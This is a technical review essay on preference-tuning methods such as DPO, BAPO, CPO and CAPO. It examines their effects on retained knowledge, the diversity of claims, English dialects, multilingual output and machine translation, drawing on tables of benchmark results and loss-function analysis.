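In *BAPO*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) tested DPO with more factual questions. They tuned Phi-3-mini, a chat model with 3.8 billion parameters, toward one kind of preference at a time. Six of the preferences concerned style, such as concise or unfriendly answers, and four concerned subject areas, such as business or literature. They also tracked the probability of the base response, the untuned model's answer to each prompt. This probability fell during DPO, although the base response was neither the chosen nor the rejected answer.

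Their method, base-anchored preference optimization (BAPO), adds a penalty for this fall:

L = L_DPO + λ · max(0, log[π_ref(y_b|x)/π_θ(y_b|x)]),

where y_b is the base response and λ is usually 5. BAPO thus adds a third answer, written by the reference itself, to the two that DPO compares.

The table shows accuracy after tuning toward the style preferences. The last column averages eight of the nine printed scores, leaving out CommonsenseQA because its printed score for untuned Phi-3-mini is identical to a weaker model's and is probably an error.

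| Training | Reference in the loss | Science QA | MMLU humanities | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.8 | 55.4 | 67.9 |
| DPO | Yes | 78.5 | 53.7 | 67.5 |
| BAPO | Yes, with anchor | 81.0 | 55.1 | 68.8 |
| ORPO | No | 68.5 | 50.5 | 63.1 |
| IPO | Yes | 52.2 | 39.8 | 49.3 |

Lee and colleagues describe the losses under the older methods as significant, but the average score under DPO fell by less than half a point. Some changes were larger than the average. For example, tuning toward literature lowered the Science QA score much more than tuning toward academic writing did. Still, the model kept most of what the benchmarks test while becoming less likely to give its former answers, as we would expect if DPO mainly changed what the model states rather than what it knows.

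ORPO, which has no reference model, had a lower average, which suggests that keeping a reference in the loss helps, although ORPO beat DPO in three of the four MMLU subject groups. A reference is not enough by itself, because IPO also has one and did far worse. After tuning on the subject preferences, IPO averaged 19.8% on ARC-Challenge, a science test on which guessing gives about 25%. Missing knowledge alone would not normally push a score below guessing, so part of IPO's drop was probably a failure to answer properly.

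Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in *CapTrack*, separating what a model can do when prompted well from what it does by default. This is close to the difference between holding a fact and stating it. They tuned seven chat models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data. Relative to the original models, supervised tuning worsened their measures by 12.7% on average, and DPO worsened them by 2.4 to 2.7%, depending on the training setup. Scores for knowledge and skills held up well under DPO, but under supervised tuning they fell by 4.3% for Llama models and 11.3% for Gemma models, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics and programming. The models' developers had already post-trained them, so these figures show only the effect of further tuning.

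One of their results resembles the retraining test. Supervised tuning reduced the amount of relevant information in the Llama models' answers by 14.1%. After DPO, it rose to 4.8% above the original level. The models had probably stopped including information they could still produce. The evidence is indirect, because some prompts supplied source documents and the preference pairs may have rewarded fuller answers.

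Other projects in 2026 taught models new facts through continued pretraining, which is further training on plain text, and then applied DPO. In one experiment in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.063 during continued pretraining and by another 0.008 during the preference stage. Half of the data in the preference stage were general preference pairs, which helped prevent forgetting. *Thomson* (2026) also describes DPO as much more robust than SFT, which quickly damaged general abilities even when the training data included general examples.

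### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that forgetting depends mainly on how far training moves a model from where it started. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or reinforcement learning, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the older abilities, even though it had no KL penalty. The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL between the starting model and the tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task, and a quadratic function of it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

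The relationship was tighter in a toy experiment. A small network learned to label images of digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much this training reduced the network's earlier ability to recognise clothing. The KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. They also calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the distance from the original predictions mattered more than the training method.

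They also prove a result for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. Among distributions that give only right answers, the one closest to the starting model in reverse KL is the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up.

These findings favour staying close to the reference, but they do not show that DPO does so, because Shenfeld and colleagues did not test it. They tested a form of SimPO, which has no reference model, and it caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. Reinforcement learning without negative examples behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning, so they attribute its better retention to training on the model's own answers. Like SimPO in this experiment, DPO often trains on fixed answers from other models, but its loss function includes a reference model. The small declines that Thede and colleagues measured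 suggest that DPO can avoid most of the damage in practice.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. A straight-line fit explains 27% of the variation, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues note that a benchmark score may drop because of a format mismatch rather than a real loss. To check, they compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs internally. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against the starting model, and those trained with SFT scored 0.56. SFT had evidently changed more than the answer format. But the measure compares how paragraphs relate to one another, so it cannot show whether a particular fact survived.

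### The range of claims a model makes

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims models generate in response to open-ended prompts about a topic, whereas benchmarks test one fact at a time. They gave 27 models 200 prompts on each of 155 topics and used a language model to split the answers into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims that implied each other and calculated the effective number of claims, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the groups' frequencies. A thousand equally common claims give 1,000, while two claims that appear 90% and 10% of the time give only 1.4. Because larger samples contain more rare claims, they trimmed the samples so that each covered a similar share of what its model would generate.

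GPT-5 had the highest average, at 2,621, but the top pages of a Google search reached 3,110. Newer models made a wider range of claims than older ones in every family except Qwen.

Large models made a narrower range of claims than small ones. Medium-sized models scored about 910 on average, while small models scored 219 higher and large ones 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same content. Large models usually know more, so a narrow range of stated claims does not imply a narrow range of knowledge. The measure also counts false claims, and small models probably make more of them.

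The main comparison includes only instruction-tuned models, so it cannot show how SFT or DPO changed the range of claims. Researchers could test whether DPO narrows the range of true claims by applying the same method to published checkpoints from different training stages of OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 and checking the claims for accuracy.

Some gaps probably arise before any tuning. On topics specific to one country, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language one for five of the eight countries tested. A model trained on more local-language text might contain the missing claims, and the critics would add it as a second reference.

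### Passing on facts through a reference model

DPO's gradient shows how little of a reference's knowledge can reach the tuned model. For one preference pair, it is

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · ∇[log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)],

where

m = β[log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) − d] and d = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x).

The reference model affects the DPO update only through d, a single number for each pair. Changing d makes the update stronger or weaker but doesn't change its direction. Several references still combine into one number per pair, so in one pass through the 61,000 pairs of UltraFeedback, training receives 61,000 numbers from all the references together.

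Distillation, which trains one model to match another's next-token probabilities, conveys far more information. A single answer of 200 tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000, provides 6.4 million probabilities to match. Even plain SFT on another model's answers supplies the words that state a fact. In the toy experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning reproduced that network's balance between new learning and forgetting.

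Suppose the starting model gives Bobo-Dioulasso as the capital of Burkina Faso and a second reference model correctly gives Ouagadougou. If no preference pair mentions the country, the second model's knowledge never enters the loss. If a pair contrasts the two cities and the annotator chose Ouagadougou, the model being trained learns the fact from the label, and the second reference affects only the strength of the training signal.

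When preference labels conflict, the reference model can affect which answer training favors. Suppose the starting model's log-probability for Ouagadougou, the correct answer, is 5 lower than for Bobo-Dioulasso, a second model's is 5 higher, and annotators split evenly because they don't know the answer. With the starting model as the reference, the opposing labels cancel. With the second model as the reference and β = 0.1, labels for Ouagadougou have a weight of 0.73 and labels for Bobo-Dioulasso 0.27, so training moves the model toward the correct answer. This can happen only for answers that appear in the preference pairs, and most datasets have just one label per pair.

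In RLHF, a second reference model would score everything the tuned model writes during training, so it could pass on more information than in DPO. It still could not supply a fact that the tuned model never writes.

Preference pairs can teach a model facts, which it learns from the text of the answers and not from the frozen reference. *Style-Debiased DPO* uses such pairs to update a model's knowledge with a fraction of the compute that continued pretraining needs. When the model generated the pairs itself, what mattered most was how many of the rejected answers were factually correct. Pairs with correct rejected answers train the model against true statements, so poor preference data can suppress knowledge whatever the reference is.

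MRPO's benchmark gains do not show that knowledge transferred from the added references, because the gains did not consistently match those references' strengths. A clearer test would use facts found in only one model's training data. Researchers could train a copy of the second reference on articles about invented towns, then tune the same starting model on the same preference pairs three times. The reference would be the starting model in one run, the second reference without the added training in another, and the copy trained on the articles in the last. If only the last run produced a model that answered questions about the towns correctly, the facts must have come through the reference.

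Only half of the towns should appear in the pairs, with labels split evenly, as with the rare forms in the diversity test proposed earlier. A further run using SFT on the second model's answers about all the towns would show how much more knowledge direct training transfers.

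## Dialects, languages and writing style after preference tuning

A model can keep its facts and vary its answers while writing them all in one dialect or style, so testing whether tuning narrows linguistic patterns requires examining the language itself, preferably at several stages of training. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) did this with nine 7-billion-parameter models in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They compared two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral; four chat models built on them, Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 DPO, Zephyr and Starling; and the SFT versions of the last three. Meta had not released an SFT version of Llama 2 Chat. Tülu 2 DPO and Zephyr used DPO on the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback, while the other two chat models used reinforcement learning.

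### English dialects

The dialect test used transcripts of a guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. One player describes a secret word without using forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. The model reads the transcript up to the correct guess and must name the word. The Llama base model named it about 5% of the time and the Mistral base model about 8%, with a gap of about one percentage point between dialects. After alignment, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. The table shows how many points two SFT models gained over the Mistral base model.

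| SFT model | Indian English | Nigerian English | US English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT (later Zephyr) | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (later Starling) | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

SFT improved scores on every dialect, but American English gained most. Preference tuning changed the scores much less. DPO significantly improved Zephyr's score on American English, and none of Starling's changes was significant. Most of the gap between American English and the other dialects therefore opened during SFT, before training involved a DPO reference model.

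SFT may have revealed the gap rather than created it. The base models failed so often that their scores could differ little between dialects. Once a model learns to play the game, its scores can reflect how well it already understood each dialect. Output format also affected the results. Qwen's chat model at first scored below its base version because it explained its guesses and hit the ten-token limit. With 100 tokens, it did best on American English, like most of the other models. The test measures only how well a model understands a dialect, so it cannot show whether tuning made the model less likely to write in one.

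### Other languages and national opinions

Alignment often improved these models in other languages, even though developers intended most of them mainly for English. Ryan and his co-authors tested nine languages, from Finnish to Telugu. On multiple-choice reading comprehension, the aligned models improved significantly in most languages and never became significantly worse. In a second test, which required copying the answer to a question from a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr declined significantly in six of the nine. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

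The difference between the two models is likely due to their SFT data. About 13.1% of Tülu's SFT examples were not in English, mostly because the data included conversations shared by ChatGPT users, while Zephyr's SFT data were 99.9% English. Tülu's data contained only 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's contained none. Both models then learned from the same preference dataset through DPO, so neither that dataset nor the method accounts for the difference. However, their base models also differed, and Ryan and colleagues say that they could not test causes directly with published models.

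Alignment also changed whose opinions the models' answers matched. Ryan and his co-authors compared each model's answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's answers agreed 2.5 points more with Nigerians than with Americans, while Llama 2 Chat's agreed 3.5 points more with Americans. Agreement with Americans also grew relative to Jordanians and Chinese, but not significantly relative to Germans or Australians. The other models showed similar trends. Without an SFT version of Llama 2 Chat, nobody can tell how much of its shift came from SFT and how much from preference tuning.

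A reward can have little effect on subjects outside the training prompts. The reward model used to train Starling ranked countries much as Americans do, with a correlation of 0.93 with a 2017 Gallup poll. Starling did not end up with this ranking, and its preferences among countries stayed close to those of the other Mistral-based models. This fits the earlier point that preference pairs do not directly control forms they leave out, so the pretrained model's tendencies remain on such subjects.

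### Grammar and vocabulary

Tuned models also have a recognisable prose style. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of thousands of human texts, including fiction, news, podcasts and academic articles, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared each continuation with what the human had written next by counting 66 features of grammar and rhetoric.

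GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at 5.3 times the human rate, and nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives) at 2.1 times the human rate. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 showed similar tendencies, while the base versions stayed closer to human usage. Classifiers typically distinguished an instruction-tuned model's text from human text with 93 to 98% accuracy, but a simple classifier was only about 75% accurate for the base models. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

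The tuned models also overused certain words in every kind of writing. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's continuations, at 155 times the human rate. The base models' overuse of words was mostly accidental. Llama 3 8B, for example, used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one continuation repeated the name 308 times.

Using the same constructions in every genre lowers across-prompt diversity. Pretraining data cannot fully explain the differences between Llama's base and instruction-tuned versions, because both versions share those data. The comparison cannot identify which stage is responsible, since the instruction-tuned versions had been through both SFT and preference tuning. Reinhart and colleagues say the lack of public documentation prevents a more precise answer.

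Later models show the same tendency. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and 33% more adjectives. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people use a larger vocabulary and vary their phrasing more than language models do. These comparisons also don't show which training stage is responsible.

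### Overused words and human raters

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to link such words to human feedback. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B complete 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the tuned model's, a 29-fold increase. "Nuanced" rose by a factor of 84, though that figure is based on only one or two uses by the base model. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors had.

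Juzek and Ward then asked whether people prefer texts with more of these words. The tuned model wrote many versions of the same abstracts, and they chose 30 pairs of similar length that differed most in their use of the overused words. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, because technology companies often hire raters there. After they excluded careless answers, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of the words.

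This evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. Juzek and Ward's main test treats every rating as independent, although one person gave as many as 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", only 46.6% of ratings favoured it. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may have noticed the word and disliked it.

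Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain the increases by itself. At β = 0.1, DPO's target would raise the 52.4% preference to 72% if the reference model assigned both versions equal probability. That is an odds ratio of 2.6 for a whole abstract containing several of the words, whereas "underscore" alone rose 29-fold. A much lower β could amplify the preference further, or the model could have learned the words earlier, during SFT. Juzek and Ward say instruction tuning is not known to cause such overuse, but Parikh's finding that "serendipity" became a favourite during SFT suggests that it can.

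These words were rare in the base model and became common after tuning, which does not fit the complaint that a reference keeps rare forms rare. If the SFT model still rarely used them, DPO made them common despite the reference's low probabilities. If they had already become common during SFT, the reference would have helped keep them common. Counting these words in the published SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 3 would help distinguish the two cases.

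### African American Language in reward models

When annotators or reward models favour standard English, preference tuning adds to the disadvantage a dialect already has in the reference model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The study used rules to rewrite 1,843 prompts and their paired answers from a standard benchmark into this dialect. The reward models' agreement with the original preference labels fell by 4 points on average, and the fall was significant for 12 of the 17.

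In one example, a reward model correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave out the number when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt left out "is" and the possessive ending, as is common in African American Language, the model scored the answer with the number higher. All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English than to answers rewritten in African American Language, even when the prompt was in that dialect.

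The results for text written by people are less clear. Mire and co-authors scored 2,365 tweets and other short texts alongside mainstream versions. Six reward models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the originals higher and two showed no significant difference. The rewriting rules may therefore have produced awkward sentences that lowered the scores. Speakers of the dialect had rated the output of one set of rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the human-written texts also lacked the prompts that reward models normally expect.

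At least three of the 17 were DPO models. Their scores are DPO's implicit rewards, so they measure what DPO changed rather than what the reference model already favoured. DPO had shifted all three toward mainstream English on the rewritten benchmark, but toward African American Language on the human-written texts.

Most of the other reward models assign scores without a reference model, so any bias in their scores must come from their preference data or the pretrained models they were built on. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets and consider this a plausible partial cause of the bias. Adding a second reference model that used the dialect more often would not correct the preference labels, and at a low β, DPO's target would still amplify even a slight bias in them. Developers also need to ask what speakers want, since Mire and colleagues cite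 a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English.

### Answers in the wrong language

Sometimes a more common language displaces the one the user wanted. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) use the term "language confusion" for responses partly or wholly in an unwanted language. Their benchmark covers 15 languages and counts a response as correct only if every line is in the right language. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for some of the models they tested.

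| Model | Prompt in the language wanted | English prompt asking for another language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Command R+ | 99.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |

Llama 3 answered 98.3% of Spanish prompts correctly but none of the Korean ones, mostly because it switched to English. Llama 3.1 answered every Korean prompt in Korean, so the new version removed nearly all of this problem. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) also reports substantial language confusion in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had no multilingual instruction tuning.

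Marchisio and colleagues found that base models and English-centric instruction-tuned models were the most prone to language confusion, and that multilingual SFT and preference tuning reduced it. Some of the variety that tuning removes is therefore unwanted language switching. They also found that higher sampling temperatures made the confusion worse. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), only 30% of the OLMo 2 base model's responses at a temperature of 1.2 passed the line-by-line language check.

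That paper also compared tuning methods under identical conditions. ORPO, which has no reference model, kept responses in the right language about as well as SFT or slightly better, and much better than DPO. DPO's reference may have preserved the model's earlier tendency to switch languages, but the loss function could also explain the difference. SFT and ORPO directly raise the probability of the chosen answer, whereas DPO can widen the gap between two answers while both become less likely. In *TLPO* (2026), which proposes a correction applied to individual tokens, SFT produced the right language in 99.14% of responses. DPO and ORPO both did less well, so removing the reference was not enough to match SFT. However, SFT also reduced accuracy on other tasks the most.

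### Multilingual tuning without a reference

Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, kept the preference pairs the same and changed the loss. Each pair contained a machine translation and the version a human editor had corrected, which served as the chosen answer. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 pairs, 100 for each of eight target languages. Their method, confidence-aware preference optimization (CAPO), has no reference model:

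L = −log σ( β[log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)] + α · log π_θ(y_w|x)/log π_θ(y_l|x) ).

They set β to 0.1 and α to 2. Unlike SimPO, CAPO does not divide by answer length, because tokenisers split text in some languages into more pieces than in others. GPT-4 Turbo then scored the tuned models' answers to general questions from 1 to 10.

| Language | Untuned | DPO | SimPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
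| English | 7.83 | 8.12 | 6.49 | 8.08 |
| German | 7.43 | 7.01 | 7.25 | 7.07 |
| Italian | 6.80 | 7.16 | 6.87 | 7.39 |
| Chinese | 6.55 | 6.60 | 6.87 | 7.62 |
| French | 7.01 | 6.93 | 6.72 | 7.40 |
| Spanish | 6.73 | 7.07 | 7.72 | 7.09 |
| Japanese | 6.85 | 6.71 | 6.75 | 7.18 |
| Average | 7.03 | 7.09 | 6.95 | 7.40 |

The scores measure quality rather than diversity. CAPO had the highest average and SimPO the lowest, but both work without a reference model, so removing the reference does not explain CAPO's gain. In German, all three methods scored below the untuned model. This suggests that the preference pairs they shared were the cause, although there were only 80 test prompts per language.

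The extra term probably doesn't work the way Pokharel and colleagues describe. They say the ratio grows when the model clearly favours the chosen answer, but log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio in the printed formula shrinks. If the two answers are equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the term adds 2 to the margin. This cuts the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.12, while pairs where the model strongly favours the rejected answer keep most of their weight. CAPO's advantage may therefore come from giving less weight to pairs with nearly equal probabilities, which are common when an editor has changed only a word or two.

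## Translation

A sentence usually has several correct translations, so a translation model can lose variety without becoming more accurate. Suppose human translators render the German sentence "Sie hat auch angerufen" as "She also called" 45% of the time, "She called too" 30%, "She phoned as well" 15% and "She rang as well" 10%. Suppose too that readers' preferences follow the same proportions, so that they choose "She also called" over "She called too" in 60% of comparisons.

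| | She also called | She called too | She phoned as well | She rang as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translators | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Model that fits them exactly, most probable output only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DPO target at β = 0.1, with that model as the reference | 98.9% | 1.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| DPO target at β = 0.1, with a uniform reference | 98.3% | 1.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

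The second row involves no preference tuning. The model has learned all four translations, but users see only the first if the system always outputs the most probable one. The last two rows are almost the same, so at this β the loss of variety comes almost entirely from amplifying a mild preference and hardly depends on whether the reference model favours the common wording.

### Lexical loss before preference tuning

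Machine translation had a vocabulary problem before anyone applied DPO to it. In *Lost in Translation*, Vanmassenhove (2019) set out to measure how much lexical richness machine translations lose compared with human ones, using an older phrase-based statistical system and two kinds of neural network for English–French and English–Spanish. Her doctoral thesis, *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2019), covers the same work.

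Some of Vanmassenhove's measures describe the richness of the whole vocabulary, and others compare how often each possible translation of a word appears. For example, English "also" can become "también", "además" or "igualmente" in Spanish. If the most common of these is more frequent in machine translations than in human ones, and the others are rarer, the system has exaggerated a pattern in its training data. Grammatical forms add to the number of possible translations. The thesis lists three French adjectives for "uncountable", four forms of one adjective for "smart" and nine forms of one verb for "see". Vanmassenhove suggests that the loss of diversity may therefore go beyond synonyms and rare words, and may help explain gender bias and errors in languages with many word endings.

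These systems learned from sentences paired with human translations, without preference pairs or a DPO reference model. The human translations may themselves have a restricted vocabulary. Vanmassenhove cites the translation scholar Berman, who called this "quantitative impoverishment", and a study by Kruger that found lexical loss in translations compared with original texts.

The systems can then narrow this vocabulary further. In theory, likelihood training reproduces the proportions in its data, as SFT does. But a rare word may appear too few times for a system to learn when to use it, and translation systems usually output something close to their most probable translation. Vanmassenhove tested the systems on their own training sentences as well as new ones, which is useful because if a system drops a word from a training sentence, its training data at least included the word in that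 context. *Machine Translationese* (2021) also treats changes in linguistic complexity as an effect of algorithmic bias.

### Contrastive preference optimization

Reference translations are also not always the best available. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compared human translations from a standard dataset with the output of GPT-4 and of ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. For translation into English, the automatic quality metric KIWI-XXL scored ALMA's version above the human one in 73% of cases. SFT would teach a model to imitate the human versions, including their flaws.

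Their method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), changes both the data and the loss. For each source sentence, they took the human translation, GPT-4's and ALMA's, and scored all three with KIWI-XXL and a second metric, XCOMET. The translation with the highest average score became the chosen answer and the one with the lowest the rejected answer. They note that even the rejected translation may be very good. Some pairs may therefore train the model to avoid an acceptable wording because another scored slightly higher.

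CPO replaces DPO's reference model with a uniform distribution, which gives every translation the same probability. The two reference terms in the DPO loss then cancel, leaving

L_prefer = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) ).

This saves the memory and computing time that a second model would need. Xu and colleagues justify the change with an inequality. Imagine a reference model π_w that matches the distribution of preferred translations perfectly. Let a be β times the tuned model's log-ratio between the chosen and rejected answers, and let c be the same quantity for π_w. The DPO loss is then −log σ(a − c). If c is not negative, so that the ideal model never favours the rejected answer, a little algebra gives

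−log σ(a − c) ≤ −log σ(a) + c.

Since c does not depend on the tuned model, lowering the loss with the uniform reference also lowers an upper bound on the loss with the ideal reference. But the two losses may have different minima, and the ideal reference is not the SFT model that DPO normally uses.

A uniform reference provides no protection against bad text, because it treats a string of random words like any sentence. Xu and colleagues therefore require the tuned model to stay close to the preferred translations, as measured by the forward KL from π_w to π_θ. In practice, this becomes an SFT term on the chosen answers:

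L_CPO = L_prefer − log π_θ(y_w|x).

CPO thus replaces a reverse KL toward a frozen model with a forward KL toward a set of translations. This matters for variety when labels disagree. If readers prefer "She also called" to "She called too" 60% of the time, and the model produces only these two sentences, the preference term alone leads to a 98/2 split at β = 0.1, the likelihood term alone to 60/40, and the full CPO loss to about 61/39. An automatic metric, however, ranks a given pair the same way every time, so if it scores "She also called" higher, both terms push the model toward using only that sentence.

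Xu and colleagues trained ALMA on about 22,000 sentence pairs in ten translation directions, using β = 0.1. The table gives average KIWI-XXL scores.

| Model | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA, no further tuning | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| DPO | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| CPO | 85.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4 | 83.8 | 82.6 |

KIWI-XXL had also helped select the training pairs, so its scores could be biased in favor of CPO. As a check, four bilingual speakers rated 400 Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 for ALMA to 5.16 after CPO.

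Removing the reference model explains only part of CPO's gain over DPO. Xu and colleagues report that adding the likelihood term to ordinary DPO improved it significantly, and that removing either of CPO's two terms made it worse. Their main experiments measure translation quality, not lexical variety, so they do not show whether the uniform reference preserved a wider range of wordings.

### The systems that supply the candidates

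CPO has no reference model in its loss, but its results still depended heavily on where the translations came from. In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) repeated Xu and colleagues' training with the same starting model and settings, and compared CPO with SFT on the chosen translations. They then removed sources of candidate translations one at a time, or fixed which source supplied the chosen translation.

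The table covers translation from English, using pairs selected with a version of XCOMET. CometKiwi is another neural quality metric. chrF measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

| Training | Candidate translations | XCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.9 | 81.2 | 49.5 |
| SFT | Human, GPT-4 and ALMA | 92.4 | 81.7 | 50.3 |
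| CPO | Human, GPT-4 and ALMA | 92.8 | 83.6 | 47.7 |
| CPO | GPT-4 and ALMA only | 92.4 | 82.0 | 50.7 |
| CPO | Human and ALMA only | 92.2 | 83.2 | 46.8 |
| CPO | Human translation always chosen | 87.0 | 80.0 | 39.8 |

CPO did better than SFT on the neural metrics with all three sources, but its chrF was lower, meaning its translations shared less text with the human ones. The chrF scores show that preference tuning moved the wording away from the human translators' and that removing the human candidates reversed this. A lower chrF does not mean lower diversity. It does not necessarily mean worse translation either, since "She called too" loses points if the human translator wrote "She also called".

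The last row is harder to explain, because training that always favoured human translations made the model's output less like them and worse by every metric. SFT on human translations did not have this effect, scoring 92.4 on XCOMET and 50.1 on chrF, so the likely cause is the contrast with the rejected answers. Those answers came from GPT-4 or ALMA itself. Lowering the probability of text that the model would normally write may have shifted probability to worse translations, as happens in DPO.

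Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also built pairs entirely from ALMA's own output, sampling 50 translations of each sentence. This worked about as well as using three systems, and the metrics agreed with one another more often. But if ALMA almost never writes "She rang as well", 50 samples are unlikely to include it.

### Labels that miss omissions

Automatic metrics can also favour the wrong translation. *M²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that quality metrics often give high scores to fluent translations that leave something out. In one example, a customer complains about a Sichuan dish whose name literally means "mouth-watering chicken". KIWI-XXL gave 62.0 to a translation that called it "cold chicken" and 54.5 to one that kept the literal name, although a separate check for faithfulness rated only the second a full match. A model trained on this pair, ranked by KIWI-XXL score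 alone, would learn to avoid the more faithful wording.

M²PO (multi-perspective multi-pair preference optimization) multiplies the KIWI-XXL score by a language model's faithfulness rating, from 0.1 to 1. It later gives increasing weight to the tuned model's own confidence. It also ranks eight translations of a sentence and pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. With CPO's likelihood term, this raises the probability of four translations of the same sentence instead of one. That might preserve variety, but the paper's main tests cover only quality and faithfulness.

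One study combined M²PO with several preference losses, starting from the 9-billion-parameter translation model GemmaX2. On a 2023 test set, the untuned model had an XCOMET score of 87.2. DPO raised it to 88.5 and CPO to 88.6, so the reference model in the loss made almost no difference here. Adding M²PO raised these scores to 89.2 and 89.7, respectively. M²PO changes both the loss and the pairs, but CPO with M²PO's scoring and one pair per sentence reached 89.2. Better labels thus account for roughly half of M²PO's gain over ordinary CPO.

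These results don't settle whether the reference model matters in translation, because Xu and colleagues found a much larger gap between DPO and CPO with a different starting model and different data. They do suggest that using a reference model doesn't carry a fixed penalty.

### Learning from old corrections

Post-edits, which are human corrections of machine translations, can carry an old model's wording into a new one. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies replace their translation models faster than they can afford new corrections. The available post-edits so correct an older system's output and may be worse overall than the new model's own translations. They can still be useful on a few points, such as following the company's style guide.

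Editors mostly fix errors and leave the rest. In a set of about 24,000 English–Hindi segments, 55% of the post-edits were closer in wording to the old system's translation, and 24% were closer to the new model's. The old system therefore shaped the training data, although it was not used as a reference model.

Dhaipule and colleagues used these corrections to tune a 120-billion-parameter model, with the old translation as the rejected answer and the post-edit as the chosen one. Because the post-edit is not a good target, their loss pushes down both answers while keeping the model close to its own translation, y_b:

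L = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l) + λ · max(0, log[π_ref(y_b|x)/π_θ(y_b|x)]).

The last term is the anchor from BAPO, the method that protects a model's former answers. The quantities r_w and r_l are DPO's implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected answers, with an added forward KL between the reference model and the tuned model at each token.

The main measure was the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks, as judged by a language model. Ordinary DPO lowered it by 0.4 percentage points, which is within the noise, and SFT raised it by 1.8. StalePO raised it by 14.9 points for Hindi and 4.6 for Turkish, and professional translators found a gain of 13.8 points on a sample of the Hindi output. The three parts of the method each achieved little alone. The downward push and the anchor together gained 7.4 points, and adding the token-level KL doubled the gain. However, accuracy fell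 by 5.4 points according to the language model and 3.5 according to the translators.

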